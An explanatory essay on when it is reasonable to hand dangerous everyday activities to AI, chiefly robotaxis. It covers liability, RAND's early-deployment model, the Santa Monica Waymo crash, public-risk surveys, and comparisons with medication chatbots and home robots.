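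In the United States, someone injured by a driverless car would have to rely on state law. They could sue the operator for negligence or the manufacturer for a defective product, and the company would probably settle if video of the crash was clear. If it didn't, their lawyers might need experts to examine the software, which could cost more than the compensation for a minor injury. In the Benavides case, a jury could at least divide the blame between Tesla and a human driver. With a robotaxi, the operator, the carmaker and the software supplier will more often dispute which of them is to blame.

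A new EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and keeps the manufacturer responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the car safe. A company can't reduce what it owes a victim just because a hacker exploited the defect. Courts can also order the company to disclose evidence, and presume that the product was defective if it refuses. These evidence rules may matter most to the cyclist, since the company holds the recordings.

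## When is it reasonable to hand a dangerous everyday activity to AI?

Liability law may compensate an injured cyclist, but it doesn't settle whether it was reasonable to put a driverless taxi on the road beside her. Driving is a good case for studying that question because police record crashes, governments estimate mileage, and at least one robotaxi company publishes its own figures. Few other everyday tasks that people might hand to AI are measured this well.

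### The argument for starting early

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies. One lets people buy self-driving cars as soon as the cars are slightly safer than human drivers, and the other waits until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and do 80% of American driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the second, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040. They spread faster, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives. Starting early saved more lives in the long run in every scenario. (Kalra disclosed that her spouse was president of the self-driving company Nuro, and RAND says he had no influence on the work.)

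The cars save few lives at first. If cars that are 10% safer do 2% of the driving in a country with 39,000 road deaths a year, they prevent 39,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 78 deaths. Nearly all of the 1.1 million prevented deaths come later, so the argument depends on an early start making the cars improve and spread sooner. Waymo built its record with at most a few thousand cars, so the argument is a good reason to allow limited services early but a weaker one for selling mediocre cars to millions of people.

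Regulators also couldn't apply a 10% threshold in practice. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet would have to drive about 51 billion miles to show that its death rate was 10% lower than human drivers', which would take Waymo about 245 years at its present pace. A regulator who approved a car for being 10% safer would be guessing, and might approve one that was more dangerous than a human driver.

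More driving could also cancel out a small safety improvement. Koopman told Zipper that "civilized countries" count road deaths per person instead of per mile. By that measure, an 11% increase in travel would cancel the benefit of cars that are 10% safer per mile, but travel would have to double to cancel a halving of the death rate. RAND's model allows for changes in how much people drive, but nobody yet knows how large they will be.

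Kalra thought the right safety threshold for selling self-driving cars probably lay somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She did not conclude that they should go on sale as soon as they beat the average driver, because a crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the whole industry.

A neurosurgeon writing in The New York Times in December 2025 argued on public-health grounds for moving faster on self-driving cars. Doctors end a trial early when a treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo, and he thought self-driving cars had reached that point. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Schneier also presents the opposite argument, from a co-author of a book on automated driving who thinks a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted.

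The second argument misdescribes drug trials. Doctors halt a trial when patients who take the drug do worse than those who don't, and some deaths are expected in both groups. But the neurosurgeon's comparison leaves out that trial patients consent, and that an independent committee monitors the results and can recommend stopping. A successful trial is also evidence only for the drug that was tested. By the same logic, Waymo's record supports putting more Waymo cars on city streets, but not Tesla's cars, or Waymo's on freeways.

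### Who gains, and who is newly at risk?

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a city over ten years, and robotaxis doing the same driving would kill 60. Perhaps 40 of those 60 would also have died with human drivers, while the other 20 would have lived. The change would then save 60 of the original 100 people, but the families of those 20 could fairly object that it killed their relatives.

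Such victims are likely because software fails in different situations than people do. Henry Liu of Mcity told Zipper that about 95% of the accidents and disengagements of self-driving cars happen in situations that are routine for a human driver. Encountering a stopped school bus is one such situation.

Safety measures have killed people before who would otherwise have lived. Early American airbags saved thousands of people but killed more than 100 children, some of them in minor crashes. Regulators kept airbags but allowed weaker ones and told parents to put children in the back seat. That seems the right model for self-driving cars. Airbags saved enough lives overall to justify keeping them, and the children they endangered deserved a quick fix, even though few were killed.

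Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrians around it have not agreed to the risk it creates. In 2017 a German government commission on the ethics of automated driving wrote that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved. This is better read as a requirement that automated driving reduce the risk to people outside the car, regardless of how it changes the risk to passengers. A ban on all risk to bystanders would also rule out human driving, which pedestrians did not agree to either.

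Bystanders seem to disagree about self-driving cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed them more favourably than drivers did. But in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 Americans, 61% thought a car with an average driver was safer to meet at a crosswalk, and 11% thought a driverless car was.

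It is hard to weigh a rare, very large failure against many small gains. Suppose a fleet prevents 1,000 deaths a year, and one successful attack on it would kill 5,000 people. The fleet saves lives on average if such attacks happen less than once every five years, but nobody can reliably estimate how often they would happen. Hospitals can also treat 5,000 casualties much better over five years than in one night. A city can limit the damage from an attack by not letting one company's software do most of its driving.

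### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car was empty, having just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was travelling at 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

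Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and that in the company's model a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has not published an impact speed or a probable cause.

Waymo's comparison is plausible because, if the car and the human driver braked equally hard, the car would only have had to start braking about a third of a second sooner to hit at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

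Waymo's comparison leaves out the choice of speed, because it gives the human driver the same starting speed as the car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car showed "appropriate caution", given that there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. At 17 mph, a driver who takes one second to react travels about 9 metres before slowing to 14 mph. At 12 mph, the same driver in the same car would stop in less than 8 metres, before reaching the girl. The Waymo, which reacts faster, would have stopped even sooner. The choice of speed therefore mattered at least as much as the reaction time.

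College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026) reports that critics saw the crash as evidence that companies are running a dangerous experiment in public, while supporters of the technology pointed to the girl's minor injuries as a sign of its safety. One crash can't establish either view. The minor injury in Santa Monica hardly changes Waymo's overall injury record, but that record doesn't show how fast the cars pass a school when parents are dropping off children.

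In reply to a reader's question about the school bus violations, Koopman expected people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. He granted that this might not be best on utilitarian grounds, but wrote that "this is what society will demand in practice". He also called comparing overall statistics invalid.

He is probably right about what people will demand. But deciding on the basis of incidents introduces a serious bias, because the hundreds of injury crashes that Waymo's cars have apparently avoided produced no video and no investigation. Incidents are most useful for working out what to measure. After the Santa Monica incident, that would include the cars' speed near schools at drop-off time and how often they have to brake hard there for a child.

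### How safe do people want the cars to be?

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three studies on how safe Americans require self-driving cars to be. In the first, 1,745 people used a slider to set the lowest level of safety at which they would accept a ride, half of them in a self-driving car and half with a human driver for a ride-hailing company. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. Half of the participants thought that at least 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Those who rated their own driving as safer required a safer self-driving car.

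Part of this demand is not specific to AI. In the third study, with 1,925 people, the average participant wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68%.

The third study also casts doubt on overconfidence as an explanation. The researchers told half the participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. Those participants then placed their own driving at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also demanded less of human drivers than the others did, but about the same of self-driving cars.

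In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent tested indirectly how safe people in China and South Korea want self-driving cars to be. They showed participants a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and asked whether each was acceptable. Some participants judged human-driven traffic and others self-driving traffic. For self-driving traffic to be equally acceptable, its death rate had to be 4.7 times lower in China and 5.5 times lower in South Korea. The Chinese result does not independently confirm the one in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019), because both papers use the same 499 responses.

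For injuries, participants demanded less, wanting self-driving cars to be 2.4 times as safe as human drivers in China and 4 times as safe in South Korea. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, or 2.8 times after the harshest adjustments for unreported crashes and empty cars. Its record on city streets comes close to or exceeds what these participants wanted. For deaths, there is not yet enough evidence to tell.

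People accept more risk in practice than they say they would in surveys. Half of the South Korean participants said they would accept human driving only if it killed no more than one person in 100,000 a year, but South Koreans kept driving even though the actual rate was 8.5 per 100,000.

Distrust seems to matter more than fear in whether people accept the risk of a self-driving car. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each as safe as the average driver. The students found the risk of the self-driving car less acceptable, and their lower trust in it accounted for the difference, while fear and dread did not.

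### Chosen and imposed risks

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behavior what risks they accept. He compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with estimates of their benefits. He concluded that people tolerate roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. Liu and colleagues point out that his method assumes society has already found about the right balance between risk and benefit. That assumption is doubtful for road traffic, because people tolerate its risks partly because they have to get to work.

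In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from Oregon to rate 30 activities and technologies. The participants wanted stricter standards for imposed risks, but also for risks that were unfamiliar or outside their control. *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog summary of later work by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes how these researchers came to question Starr's explanation and to suspect that people mind imposed risks largely because such risks often have other bad features, such as the potential for catastrophe.

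A pedestrian has reason to demand a stricter standard of robotaxis than of human drivers, because one fault could affect thousands of robotaxis at once, and human drivers have no equivalent. Her lack of choice about the risk doesn't justify a stricter standard, since she doesn't choose the risk from human drivers either.

### What Americans say now

*5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, in which 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. Among those who had already ridden in one, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of the rest. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports a similar gap among 8,567 adults. Familiarity probably explains some of the gap, but people who already like the idea are also the first to try it.

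In YouGov's May survey, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in, and 7% chose a driverless car. The evidence on injuries favours driverless cars on the streets where Waymo operates, but the question covered every driverless car, and for most companies there is no good evidence either way. The public may be growing less sceptical. In May, 28% expected driverless cars to be good for road safety and 32% expected them to be bad, compared with 19% and 39% in an earlier YouGov poll, *Driverless Cars*.

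Better crash figures will not persuade everyone. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* reports another poll, in which 42% of Americans said they would refuse a robotaxi even if someone assured them it was 100% safe. Some may not have believed the assurance. Others may worry about taxi drivers losing their jobs, which 59% of YouGov's respondents named as a disadvantage.

Batur and Pendyala also found that three in four Americans want communities to have a say in how transport uses AI, and that people who have ridden in a self-driving car want this just as much. A local vote would also partly answer the complaint that nobody asked the bystanders.

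### Who answers for a crash when nobody was driving?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the person closest to a failed machine absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and the company behind it. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, largely fits this description because prosecutors charged her but not the company.

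Even when a car has no driver, a person can still take the blame for the system's failure. That person could be the remote worker in Michigan who wrongly answered "No" to a question about a school bus, or a child who ran into the road, since both are easier to picture than a committee that approved a software release.

In both cases, people's decisions shaped what the car did, even though nobody was driving. Whoever at Waymo turned down the Austin district's request to keep the cars off the road at school travel times had more time, information and power to prevent harm than the remote worker. Before opening a service, a company could make such people easier to identify by naming the person who must stop it after a stated number of violations.

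### Losing the skill, and defending the habit

Half of YouGov's respondents expected driverless cars to make people worse drivers. Bainbridge's argument about plant operators suggests they are right, and that the loss of skill will show in the worst conditions. Robotaxis will take over easy trips first, leaving people to drive on icy or unmapped roads with less practice than before.

Even a large loss of driving skill might not cancel the safety benefit of handing most driving to AI. Suppose a woman drives 10,000 miles a year and hands 9,000 of them to a robotaxi that crashes a fifth as often as she does. She still drives the other 1,000 miles herself, but her crash rate triples. She can then expect as many crashes as she used to have in 9,000 × 0.2 + 1,000 × 3 = 4,800 miles, about half her previous yearly total. But most of the remaining risk comes from her own driving, so refresher lessons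 would become more valuable.

Kara Kockelman told 林 that a century ago people feared lifts without operators but soon got used to them. People may get used to driverless cars in the same way, but the comparison understates the risk of the cars, because a lift runs in a closed shaft and its passengers never need the operator's skill.

If robotaxis become common, people who drive themselves may have to justify it. According to Waymo's figures, a human who drives 10,000 miles a year on the streets it serves will be in an injury crash about once every 26 years, while one of its cars driving the same distance will be in one about every 148 years. A driver at the American alcohol limit is roughly three or four times as likely to crash as a sober one, and driving above that limit is a crime. The difference in risk between an average driver and a Waymo may be about as large.

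Ordinary driving is still acceptable today. Someone who has been drinking can usually wait or call a taxi, but most people have no robotaxi to call, and many who do would find it too expensive. Sober, attentive drivers are also safer than the average driver. The duty to stop driving would grow as alternatives became cheap and reliable, and it would apply first to the most dangerous drivers. A court could reasonably tell a repeat drunk driver to use robotaxis. For everyone else the question is some way off, since Kockelman expects self-driving cars to take about 20 years to provide most car trips in many American cities. Even then, a city would be wise to keep some people who can drive, in case a fault stops the fleet.

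### Medicines and home robots

The arguments about driving apply to another task only if somebody can check how well the AI does it and limit the harm when it fails. The table compares a robotaxi with a robot that does housework and a chatbot that gives advice about medicines.

| | City robotaxi | Medication advice | Home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone count exposure? | Yes, at Waymo, in miles | The developer can count conversations, but outsiders can't | The maker can log hours of use |
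| Do people report harm? | Yes, American companies must report crashes | Seldom, because a doctor may not know about the advice | Sometimes, if the injury is serious |
| Is the domain bounded? | Yes, by roads, speed and weather | Only if the developer restricts the questions | Partly, but every home is different |
| Is there a safe stop? | Usually, at the roadside | Often, by referring the person to a pharmacist | Often, but not while lifting someone |
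| Can one fault strike everyone? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Harm from medication advice is the least likely to be reported. If people ask a chatbot ten million questions about medicines a week and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, the chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a week, scattered across a country. The public would know if a robotaxi fleet injured 100 people a week, but a hospital that treats a patient for a bad combination of drugs may never ask where the advice came from.

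The chatbot also has no human benchmark, because it may replace a pharmacist, a web search or a guess, and nobody records how often each of those goes wrong. So neither developers nor critics can yet show whether it is safer or more dangerous than the alternative. Refusing to answer can also be dangerous, for instance when someone has to decide tonight whether to take a missed dose of insulin.

A more limited use of AI would be easier to defend. A pharmacy could have an AI system check each new prescription against the patient's other medicines, with a pharmacist reviewing every warning and a random sample of the prescriptions it passed. The pharmacy would know how many prescriptions the system had checked and roughly how many problems it had missed. The patient would bear most of the risk and could refuse the service, whereas a pedestrian can't opt out of the risk from a robotaxi.

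A home robot can usually do much less damage than a car. A 60-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second has about 30 joules of kinetic energy, whereas a two-tonne car at 30 mph has about 180,000. But a robot can also do harm through what it carries, and cutting the power doesn't always make it safe, because a two-legged robot falls over without it. The robot also puts toddlers and visitors at risk, who haven't agreed to it as the owner may have. A family could reasonably let a robot fold laundry long before letting it lift a grandparent out of the bath, where stopping halfway would be dangerous.
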